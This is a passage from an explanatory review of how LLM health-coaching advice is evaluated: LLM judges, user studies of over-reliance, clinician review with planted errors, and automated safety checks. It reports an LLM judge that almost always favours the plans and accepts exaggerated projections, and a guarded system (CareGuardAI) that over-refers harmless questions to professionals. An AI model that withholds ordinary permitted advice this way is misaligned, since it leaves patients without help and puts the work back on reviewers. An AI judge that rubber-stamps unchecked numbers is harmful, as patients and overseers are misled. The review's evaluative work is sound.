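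Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of an upper limit on steps. Steps above 9,000 bring no direct reward, but they can still improve the projected heart rate and active minutes, and many of these people had past peaks above 16,000 steps.

The sleep formula probably contributes too. The researchers selected this group for sleeping less than seven hours, but the health age formula treats anything from six to nine hours as ideal. The larger group these ten people came from slept 6.2 hours on average, and sleeping longer would not directly improve the health age of someone at that average, so the search is unlikely to suggest it. A cap on steps would remove the bad recommendation but would not make the search recommend more sleep.

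### Four or five years in 12 weeks

Some plans for inactive people with a high BMI and too little sleep projected a health age four to five years lower within 12 weeks. Clinicians considered this too optimistic. One wrote that such a drop was unlikely in a severely deconditioned patient who had only slept 30 minutes more or added a modest number of steps. In this group, clinicians found 76% of the counterfactual plans biologically plausible, compared with 82% of the others.

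The published formula doesn't support gains that large from such small changes either. Thirty more minutes of sleep is worth at most 0.8 years, and 1,000 more steps are worth 0.6 years.

Part of the gap may come from the version of the score used. The paper defines its five groups with an earlier version that lacks the correction for overlap, and the averages it reports for the 49 cases appear to come from that version too. The ten inactive people who slept enough had an average health age 8.2 years above their real age. With the group's average steps, sleep and heart rate, the corrected formula gives a difference of about 4 years and the uncorrected one nearly 8. If the plans used the uncorrected score, 1,000 steps counted for 1.3 years instead of 0.6, and the predicted gain from the change in habits worked out earlier would have been 5.9 years instead of 3.4.

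The averages also suggest that active minutes had no effect on health age. The ten fittest people walked about 13,000 steps a day and had a health age 1.2 years below their real age, almost exactly what the uncorrected step term gives by itself. The wider group they came from averaged 5 years below. One possible cause is a unit mix-up, because the prompts list active minutes per day and the formula uses minutes per week.

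The coaches liked the counterfactual plans most in the group with the doubtful projections, preferring them overall in 80% of comparisons and judging them more likely to be followed in 82%. This seriously limits the value of preference as evidence, because an exaggerated benefit, such as a promise of five years in 12 weeks, can make a plan more attractive to the people judging it.

Unlike the clinicians in Lenatti and colleagues' study, who had accepted a lower target for "good" cholesterol, these clinicians noticed that the gains were exaggerated, but the main percentages hardly reflect their doubts.

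### A judge that almost always agreed

Lee and colleagues also used an LLM judge to compare 2,613 pairs of plans. The judge preferred the counterfactual plan in 98.2% of its votes, compared with 71.4% for the coaches. The paper presents the two results as consistent. Both favor the counterfactual plan, but the coaches chose the comparison plan much more often than the judge did.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had written the plans, also judged them, rating each from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities. The counterfactual plans averaged at least 4.89 on every quality. Both kinds of plan averaged 5.00 for clarity, though the coaches had found the counterfactual plans slightly harder to understand. The largest difference was in explaining why the person should act now, which is the part the projections supply. The counterfactual plans averaged 4.98 on this, and the other plans averaged 2.86.

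The judge was also unlikely to catch an exaggerated projection, because it was instructed to treat the sensor model's projections as facts to check the plans against and to accept clearly worded projections as legitimate. If the system projected a gain of five years and the plan repeated it, the judge would count this as accurate. The counterfactual plans scored 4.92 for grounding in evidence and the others 4.15, but this score partly measures whether a plan quoted numbers that were supplied only for the counterfactual plans.

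The methods include flags for unsafe advice, invented numbers, missing medical disclaimers and factual errors, and a serious flag caps a plan's overall score at 2. The average scores for the 12 qualities are from before this cap. The paper does not report how often the judge raised these flags, or how well its repeated ratings agreed with each other or with those of a second model. It also does not compare the judge with the coaches on the 49 cases the coaches rated, which would show whether they gave high and low scores to the same plans.

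#### What an LLM judge can establish

*RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a partly overlapping Google team, tested LLM judges of health advice more directly. It compared a judge that scores answers on general principles with six human experts, one of them an experienced physician. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.43 overall and 0.36 on advice and action plans, the category closest to health coaching.

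They then removed or falsified the data behind the answers to see whether the judge would lower its scores. When the user's data were missing, the judge scored the advice 14% higher on average. When the data were false, it lowered its score in only 52% of cases. Advice written without the user's data may read more smoothly because there are no awkward details to fit in.

Replacing general scores with specific yes-or-no questions helped a great deal. Zhang and colleagues worked with experts to write more than 100 of these, and the system selects the ones relevant to each answer. Agreement on advice and action plans rose to 0.81, and the judge gave lower scores to all the advice based on false data. The method still depends on having a question that covers the danger, and the researchers warn that the system may sometimes fail to select a rare but important one.

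Ordinary code can check some of a health coach's figures by recalculating them, without a judge. *LifeAgentBench* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about lifestyle records whose answers a program can calculate, such as a person's average sleep last week. The best of 13 models answered 59% correctly when it had the records in its prompt. A coach that gets such a figure wrong may start from the wrong baseline.

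An LLM judge could reliably answer questions such as whether a health plan includes an instruction to stop if the person gets chest pain. It can do this for thousands of plans, far more than any panel of clinicians could read. But reading a plan, however carefully, will not show whether 3,000 extra steps will lower someone's heart rate.

Developers can at least test whether a judge detects exaggeration. They could double the promised gains in half the plans, also double the projections in the judge's reference data for some of those plans, and compare the scores. When only the plan is changed, the scores would show whether the judge checks the numbers against its reference data. When both are changed, they would show whether it can detect gains that are implausible in 12 weeks, as the clinicians did when they objected to a gain of five years.

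## Experiments with people who receive the advice

Coaches and clinicians can judge whether advice looks safe, but the people who receive it have to understand it and act on it. Bhattacharya and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium tested their heart-disease risk chatbot on people with no technical knowledge of AI. Few researchers had studied what a language model adds to counterfactual explanations for these users.

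### The Leuven chatbot

The chatbot's risk model is a neural network trained on 319,796 records, each with 17 features, from a health survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The network classified 91.4% of people correctly, but a program that always answered "no disease" would do equally well, because about 91.4% of people in the public version of the dataset reported no heart disease. The survey asked about disease that people already had, so the "risk" score describes who has heart disease now, not who will develop it.

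Before a conversation starts, the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, receives a description of the dataset and the patient's data. Moderation tools screen the user's messages for harmful content and attempts to manipulate the model. GPT-4 Turbo can then call the risk model or use DiCE to search for counterfactuals. It presents the result as steps, justifies each one, and offers alternatives if the user says a step is impractical. To reduce invented statements, the researchers also used a prompting method in which the model checks its draft before replying.

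Charts beside the conversation compare the patient's values with the ranges associated with a low risk score. The user can adjust a value in a chart and see how the risk score changes.

The researchers restricted DiCE to features they considered actionable, giving as examples BMI and glucose, which are bodily measurements rather than behaviours. They recommend fixed rules and an LLM judge but mention neither in their description of the finished chatbot, so the participants may have used a version without these safeguards.

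The paper also recommends prompting the language model for causal reasoning that justifies each recommendation, although the risk model provides none. One participant described getting a list of ways to "fix my walking ability" and so reduce the risk of heart disease. The survey includes a question about serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs, and heart disease is a common cause of that difficulty. Exercise might well help this participant, but the link in the data could exist mostly because heart disease makes walking difficult.

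### Thirty-four people playing patients

Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 34 adults from a Pilates studio in Leuven and through social media, mainly heart-disease groups. Their average age was 28, decades younger than the typical heart patient. Fourteen were "novices" with little or no experience of chatbots, and 20 were "informed" users who had used them before. Each participant played the role of a patient from the dataset and used the chatbot to complete three tasks.

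| Task | Succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find out why the patient's predicted risk is high | 28 of 34 (82%) | 2 minutes |
| Find a way to lower it | 32 of 34 (94%) | 3 minutes |
| Work out what a particular change would do to it | 30 of 34 (88%) | 2 minutes |

Most people seemed able to use the chatbot to learn about the risk model. Informed users scored about 19% higher than novices on the tasks, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.006). Their experience with chatbots may not explain the difference, because the two groups could also have differed in age or education. Informed users also rated the advice as easier to understand, but with so few people, that difference could be due to chance.

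All three tasks concern the model's output, not the patient's health. Nobody followed the advice, since the patients weren't real.

The study also had no group that received plain counterfactuals without a language model. Four people in an earlier pilot saw counterfactuals as charts, but the researchers used their comments to design the chatbot and didn't compare results. GPT-4 Turbo may have made the counterfactuals much easier to use, or people may have done just as well with DiCE's output in a simple table. The paper recommends a larger study with that comparison.

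### Trust without checking

About 65% of the informed users checked the chatbot's recommendations against the charts, compared with 29% of the novices. Yet the novices trusted the chatbot no less. Their trust scores were about 3% higher, but the group was too small for this difference to be meaningful. Novices tended to thank the chatbot and accept its suggestions, and one said they "did not notice anything that could lead me to mistrust it". Informed users asked more follow-up questions, and one tested the chatbot with an unrelated question about the function of a ballpoint pen.

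Bhattacharya and colleagues see this as a possible sign of over-reliance, which means accepting advice without checking it as carefully as its reliability warrants. The evidence is weak, because the percentages correspond to 13 of 20 people and 4 of 14, and a gap that large would turn up about one time in twelve if the groups were really alike. The charts are also a limited check. They draw on the same data and risk model as the recommendations, so people can use them to catch a mistake in the chatbot's wording but not a bad risk model.

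The researchers did not measure over-reliance directly, which would have been hard to do without giving people some bad advice. They saw no invented or harmful replies in the conversations, so the novices who accepted everything may not have accepted any bad advice.

The absence of harmful replies is also weak evidence of safety. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial by the UK AI Security Institute, in which 2,302 people each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about health, careers or relationships. A filter screened every reply and caught potentially harmful ones before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 people, or about 1%, would have received at least one. If the Leuven chatbot had the same failure rate, there would be a 72% chance that nobody in a study of 34 people received such a reply.

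An older experiment, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), did show people bad advice. The researchers took 150 medical questions from a website where doctors answer the public, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the model's answers and placed 44% in the "low accuracy" group. Lay readers who didn't know where the answers came from found the low-accuracy ones about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they were inclined to follow the low-accuracy advice. Current models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't help readers notice the ones that remain.

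A follow-up to the Leuven study could combine the two designs by giving some participants a counterfactual with a deliberate fault, such as a target that lowers "good" cholesterol, and counting how many object. If novices objected less often than informed users, that would be direct evidence of over-reliance.

### From a prediction to a cause

Even a patient who checks the numbers can mistake a statement about the model for a statement about their heart.

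In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted to earn more. The participants considered nine features, including an advanced degree, an office plant, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had used these features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third group also read a counterfactual for each feature. For example, they read that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

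Everyone then answered two main questions on a scale from 0 to 100. One was whether they would expect people with the feature to earn more. The other was whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of raising his salary.

People who read the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either other group. But they did not expect the features to go with higher salaries any more than people who saw only the prediction did. So the counterfactuals seem to have changed what people thought Tom should do without changing how well they thought the features predicted salary.

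A recommendation is an imperfect measure of causal belief, since someone might suggest a cheap office plant just in case it works. But for health advice, what people would recommend or do is arguably more important than what they believe. The effect was fairly small and did not appear for the degree or for working in the private or public sector, which people already believed could affect pay.

If the same holds in health, the counterfactual about steps would change beliefs little, because most people already think that walking is good for them. A counterfactual about an unfamiliar blood marker or a connection between brain regions would have more influence, because patients have no prior opinion about it. Advice about such features also tends to have the least support. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in unfamiliar subjects, but they tested only salaries. They also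 presented one feature at a time and suggest that a counterfactual with several changes might have less influence.

Their participants read a single sentence about each feature, with no reason why changing it should work. A chatbot that follows the Leuven guidelines adds such a reason, which seems likely to strengthen the causal impression. Neither study compared advice with and without a reason.

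### What a warning can correct

In a second experiment with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn gave half of each group a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that a feature can go with a higher salary without causing it. The version for people who read counterfactuals added that the explanations were also about correlations.

People who read both the counterfactuals and the note gave weaker recommendations than those who read only the counterfactuals, and about the same as those who saw only the AI system's prediction. The prediction alone also made a difference in this experiment, so the note may not have brought people back to what they would have thought without any AI. The participants also saw a reminder of the note before they answered the questions. A patient who reads a warning once, when installing an app, may have forgotten it when a message about their heart rate arrives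 six weeks later.

Warnings about chatbots in general are less useful. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual short disclaimer or one of four sets of cards about the risks of language models. The cards described the risks in general terms or specifically for health, with or without explaining why the risks arise. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

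On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.13 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. Explaining how language models produce errors had no clear additional effect. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, and average confidence was slightly lower with the cards (3.85) than with the disclaimer (3.97).

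Some loss of confidence could be good for people who know less about language models. Among participants who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew less about the models trusted them more and felt more confident about when to use them. This fits the suspicion about the Leuven novices and comes from a much larger sample. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether anyone became better at telling good advice from bad, so it is unclear whether the lower trust was better placed.

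After reading the cards, people became less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions and for help with a health condition. The cards made no detectable difference for advice about food, exercise and sleep, which is more relevant to a health coach. People may consider such advice harmless, but it can harm some people.

A warning for counterfactual advice should therefore address the specific inference the patient is likely to make. "Your heart rate helps the model guess your risk, but lowering it may not lower your risk" is closer to the note that worked than "AI can make mistakes". The warning would also have to appear next to the advice.

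### Good models and ordinary users

The Leuven participants started with a complete patient record on the screen, whereas most people who ask a chatbot about their health have to decide what to mention. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how much this difference matters in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

For an Oxford study, doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers tested three language models, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026): OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. They first gave the scenarios directly to the models. Then 1,298 people in Britain imagined themselves in one of the situations and decided what might be wrong and what to do, using either one of the models or whatever they would normally use. Science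 News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that most people in the group without chatbots used a search engine.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than those who didn't. The models nearly always recognised the condition by themselves, so almost all of the loss in accuracy on that task occurred in the conversation. When recommending the next step, the models by themselves were already wrong in about 44% of cases, and conversation added roughly another 12 percentage points to the error rate. Better communication alone would therefore not have fixed the advice about what to do.

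The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that users often didn't know what information to provide, that small differences in wording led to very different answers, and that users struggled to separate good suggestions from bad ones in the same reply. In one scenario, two people described the symptoms of bleeding on the brain. The one who reported the "worst headache ever" got the correct advice to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot suggested lying down in a dark room.

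In *Medical chatbots*, the biostatistician Lumley (2026) argues that a chatbot can be faulted for failing to ask for missing information, because knowing what to ask is part of a doctor's training and nothing in principle stops a language model from learning it. The participants were also acting, and a person with a real headache would know things about it that a written scenario leaves out. But a real patient may also be frightened or in pain, which could make symptoms harder to describe.

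#### Newer models

The three models were out of date by the time the study appeared. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the study's authors maintains that studies of newer versions point to the same problems. Some of the newer evidence comes from tests without users. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three models in that comparison sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

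In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots built on a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user about their symptoms before suggesting a list of possible diagnoses. For participants who had also received a diagnosis from a health professional, the interviewing chatbots were about 28% more likely than the user-led one to include it among their first five suggestions. They did equally well whether they asked the standard questions from medical training or chose their own.

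This supports Lumley's point, since the same language model did much better when it asked the questions. But Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list, while the Oxford study measured what people concluded, and people can ignore or misread a correct list. Neither study used the strongest models of late 2026, which probably know more medicine and may ask better questions. Only an experiment with users can show how much of that reaches the patient.

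A health agent that uses counterfactuals gets many of its numbers from records and wearable devices, but it still depends on the user to report symptoms these miss, such as knee pain or dizziness. The Leuven chatbot relies on the patient to recognise and mention such problems. An agent could instead ask about chest pain, injuries and medicines before it calls the counterfactual generator.

### From the screen to the patient

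People often act on advice from chatbots. Luettgau and colleagues contacted their participants again two to three weeks after the conversation, and 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice. In a comparison group that had chatted about hobbies, 59.5% reported following whatever advice had come up. Giving the chatbot access to personal details, which a health agent always has, raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice.

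These are self-reports, and some people may have claimed to follow advice that they soon dropped. The advice also brought no lasting improvement in well-being compared with the chat about hobbies. That is not very surprising after one 20-minute conversation, and well-being is not the same as physical health. Still, people may follow advice without benefiting from it, and a health app that reports how many users completed their step target has measured only whether they followed the advice.

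Patients can also reject correct advice because it doesn't look like treatment. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India responded to written examples of a chatbot's medical advice. They repeatedly took a recommendation to rest as a failure to do anything, and several felt a consultation without a prescription had no value. A patient who hopes for a tablet could easily react the same way to "walk 3,000 more steps a day".

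Advice can also change what happens at the doctor's. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese public hospital, in which some patients were randomly offered a chatbot to use before their appointments. The chatbot usually attached cautions when it mentioned medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but across everyone with access, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had tests rose by 2.7 points from 23%. In a smaller survey, patients with access said they were less inclined to follow their doctor's advice.

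Some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary antibiotics, and others may have been drugs that patients needed. Chen and colleagues don't assess whether patients were better off overall. The experiment means that even a routine sentence about side effects from a health agent can influence what patients ask of their doctors. If the invented patient takes a beta-blocker and the agent's message emphasizes the risks of heart drugs, the patient may arrive at the next appointment wanting to stop taking the beta-blocker.

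Developers can't rely on satisfied users to reveal such problems, because a conversation that pleases a patient may not please a doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that help people get ready to see a doctor, with 802 adults in the Google Health app. Both patients and clinicians rated a chatbot with a structured set of steps higher than a plain one. For individual conversations, however, the patients' and clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated, though many of the ratings were high, which makes a correlation harder to find.

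Participants also abandoned about 42% of the conversations before completing all the steps, which is another reason to put urgent warnings, such as the one about chest pain, near the start. Even patients who read everything may remember only "walk more", so doctors and nurses often ask patients to repeat the plan in their own words, a method called teach-back. An agent could likewise ask the invented patient how far they plan to walk this week and what would make them stop, and correct the answer if it omits chest pain.

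## Experiments with clinicians who check the advice, and what the law requires

Developers who doubt that patients will notice bad advice can have a clinician check it first, but this helps only if the clinician catches errors the patient would miss. Researchers have tested clinicians by deliberately giving them wrong answers, though apparently not yet with counterfactual advice written by a language model. The closest evidence comes from studies of diagnosis, insulin dosing and stroke rehabilitation.

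### Physicians who received planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of over-reliance on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. The group given suggestions with serious mistakes inserted by the researchers scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group given error-free suggestions. No group worked without the model, so part of the gap may be due to correct suggestions improving the second group's scores.

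*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% when the suggestion was correct to 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82% to 46%.

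A warning aimed at the individual case seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training each assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on the average accuracy rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so either one might account for the gain. The traffic light would also stay green for any mistake that all three models share, and models trained on similar text probably share quite a few.

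### Explanations that make a wrong answer convincing

The evidence that explanations help reviewers by exposing bad reasoning is poor. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. In the original results, the same predictions without explanations lowered it by 11.3 points, so the drop can't be attributed to the explanations. The explanations made little difference, even though they pointed to irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which could have revealed the bias.

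In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

| Format | Accuracy compared with working alone | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
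| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly more than chance. The paper attributes this gain to physicians spotting errors in the reasoning, but radiologists who saw the full reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none (last column). GPT-4 was right more often in the step-by-step format (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis), which explains some of the gain. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but one restricted to cases that GPT-4 got right in every format, or wrong in every format, showed no significant advantage.

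These radiologists adopted the first item in the list of five far more often when it was wrong, even though a list seems to encourage thought. Health agents that offer several options may carry the same risk.

Citations have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone and then again after seeing an answer with sources from CORA. This system searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

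Physicians abandoned a correct answer much more often when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer. They held firm in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support CORA. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, and physicians rated the support themselves, so some may have rated a citation as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. The difference is still large enough to worry about. If an agent cited a good trial of walking beside the risk model's own figures for the benefit, a busy reviewer might assume that the trial supported those figures too.

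Faulty explanations can do harm even when the recommendation stays the same. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested a program that recommends insulin doses to hospital doctors. Eight clinicians' doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without help and 0.89 units when they saw the program's dose with a sensible explanation. In ten further cases, the researchers shuffled the reasons so that they contradicted medical knowledge. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all among clinicians with one to three years of experience. The measure of benefit combines the dose's accuracy with the clinician's confidence, so it doesn't show how much the doses themselves got worse.

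Experience protects people from wrong AI advice to some degree. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool to assess skin conditions. When the AI was wrong, written explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. But the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. A clinician who approves drafts sees the AI's answer first unless the developer arranges the screen otherwise.

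### Counterfactuals as a reason to think again

Counterfactual explanations might work differently, because they make the reviewer consider what would have changed the answer. Lee and Chew tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023). Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors doing exercises and rated how well they moved. Each participant first rated the movement alone, then saw an AI rating and could revise their own. The AI rating came with the features that had influenced it most, and in one of the two conditions it also came with counterfactuals, which described how the movement would need to change to get a different rating.

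In each condition, five of the eight AI ratings were wrong and three were right. With counterfactuals, people accepted fewer wrong ratings. The paper expresses the reduction as a share of all decisions, 19% for therapists and 35% for laypeople. Dividing by the number of ratings that were actually wrong or right gives a less flattering picture:

| | Fewer wrong AI ratings accepted | Fewer right AI ratings accepted |
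|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Laypeople | 28 of 50 (56%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The therapists became more sceptical of all the AI's ratings, right or wrong. This improved their results because the researchers had arranged for most of the ratings to be wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the therapists reacted the same way, then in every 100 cases they would reject about 3 more wrong ratings and 26 more right ones. Seven therapists are too few for a precise estimate, and people may react differently when errors are rare. The laypeople did discriminate between right and wrong ratings, but by the same calculation they would also lose more than they gained.

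Therapists also took longer with the counterfactuals, needing 70 seconds per decision instead of 49. Participants trusted the counterfactual version less and found it less useful, although it led them to better decisions in this test.

Clinicians' preferences are a doubtful guide to what a review screen should show. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Explanations that scored each feature's contribution did better than counterfactuals or rules on trust, understanding and influence. But an expert agreed that all five patients in the study looked high-risk, so the participants had no wrong prediction to catch.

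### Rare errors and needless corrections

Most of these experiments include far more AI errors than a decent product would make. Harm in practice depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as how often people follow it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a more accurate system, in which pathologists read samples with AI help. The AI's output was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and 12 readings met the definition of harm from adopting a wrong output. Those 12 were one in ten of the wrong outputs and about one in 440 of all readings.

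Reviewers can also make good advice worse. An article in Medical Economics reports that when AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to check its work lowered performance significantly, partly because people tend to distrust algorithms. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. In two randomised trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians working with a language model did better than physicians without one, but not necessarily better than the model alone.

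These comparisons use questions with known answers. Counterfactual advice seldom has one, because nobody knows whether a particular patient would benefit from 3,000 more steps. A clinician can add information the agent lacks, such as angina that the patient mentioned at the last visit. Experiments with written cases can't measure how much this helps, because the researchers include all the relevant information in the case.

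### Before, sometimes or afterwards

Google's guardrailed AMIE, described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), is the best-known attempt to build a medical chatbot around a physician's approval. The chatbot interviews the patient by text but is not allowed to give individual medical advice. It then sends a summary, possible diagnoses, a proposed plan and a draft message to a primary care physician, who can edit all of these before the patient sees them.

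The researchers tested the chatbot on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians did the same interviews, also without giving advice. Independent raters generally preferred the chatbot's interviews and summaries, and the supervised process also produced better decisions. The human interviewers weren't used to withholding advice, so the comparison probably underestimates them. The test wasn't designed to measure how often the supervising physicians would catch a planted error in a plan.

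A clinic could have reviewers approve every message, send them only the messages that a program selects, or let every message go out and inspect a sample later. Suppose a clinic's agent writes 1,000 messages a week, of which 20 are unsafe. A reviewer spends 70 seconds on each message, as the therapists did, and stops 65% of the unsafe ones they read, which is roughly the rate at which the dermatology physicians resisted wrong answers when they had started with the right one.

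| Arrangement | Reviewer's time per week | Unsafe messages that reach patients | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every message | 19.4 hours | 7 | Any visible fault, including one that no program looks for |
| Review 100 selected messages, which include 15 of the unsafe ones | 1.9 hours | 10 | Faults that the selecting program recognises |
| Review a random 100 afterwards | 1.9 hours | 20 | Repeated faults, and harm that patients report |

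With these invented numbers, requiring clinicians to approve every message takes ten times as long as having them review only selected messages, and it stops three more unsafe ones. The result depends almost entirely on how well the program selects messages. If it selected only 5 of the 20 unsafe messages, about 17 would reach patients.

Review afterwards supplies information that the other two can't, although it looks useless in the table. The clinic can only learn later that the patient's knee swelled up or that their resting heart rate kept rising. A random sample also includes messages that the selecting program passed, so the clinic can find out what the program misses. A sensible arrangement would have clinicians approve anything that involves medicines, symptoms or a serious illness, use the program to select which of the remaining messages they read, and review a random sample of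 what went out unread.

### Automated checks before the clinician

Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026) built *CareGuardAI*, a set of automatic checks for chatbots that answer patients' questions. A small language model first sorts the question into a risk category and looks for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy. If important facts are missing, it asks the patient multiple-choice questions. Fixed rules turn the results into instructions, such as "do not prescribe", and GPT-4o-mini writes the answer. Another small model then gives the answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for clinical danger and one for unsupported claims. The patient receives the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise the system revises it up to three times and blocks it if it still fails.

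On 466 questions chosen to provoke unsafe answers, the first stage alone cut the share of answers with a safety violation from 19.7% (about 92 answers) to 2.8% (13). The rates for each category imply that 11 of the remaining 13 were answers to requests for a prescription, where a mistake could be most dangerous. The violation rate for these requests fell from 57.7% to 11.3%.

Some of the improvement also comes from giving less information. In the paper's opening example, a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. The unguarded answer told her to consult her doctor, said that low doses are sometimes recommended for women at risk of pre-eclampsia, and warned against regular or high doses. Nasarian and colleagues count this as prescribing. The guarded answer mentions only unspecified circumstances and risks, and refers her to her midwife or obstetrician. The researchers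 acknowledge that the system refers too many low-risk questions to professionals. A health agent that did the same would answer even questions about walking with "ask your doctor", which would return work to the reviewers it was supposed to relieve.

The results for the whole system are harder to interpret. Between 98.7% and 99.8% of answers on three test sets passed both safety thresholds, but the scores came from the same two checks that decide which answers to release. On a separate test, the check for unsupported claims gave a false answer a higher risk score than a true one about 77% of the time, and it had the most trouble with errors that sounded plausible. When the same check was used to score the whole system, it found no safe answers with serious unsupported claims, but it could have missed some.

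The screening questions are probably most worth copying, because a health agent could stop before calling its counterfactual generator if an answer rules out exercise advice. Even if programs also enforce a fixed list of actions and safe limits for targets, people still have to write the list, set the limits and decide what to do with blocked messages. They also have to read enough released messages to notice errors that look plausible, and loosen any checks that refer too many people. Nasarian and colleagues name the lack of clinicians in their system as a limitation.

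### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees only "try to build up to 3,000 more steps a day" will approve it, because it is good advice for most people. Xie, Liu and Liu, in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, propose that AI-generated health advice should reach clinicians with its platform, data sources, dates and uncertainty. Counterfactual advice needs a few more items. For the invented patient, the screen might show:

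| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Features, original and changed | Steps 4,000 → 7,000 a day (phone, last four weeks). Heart rate 80 and BMI 31 unchanged (clinic, March). |
| Effect on the risk model | 59% → 48%. This is a prediction, not a measured benefit. |
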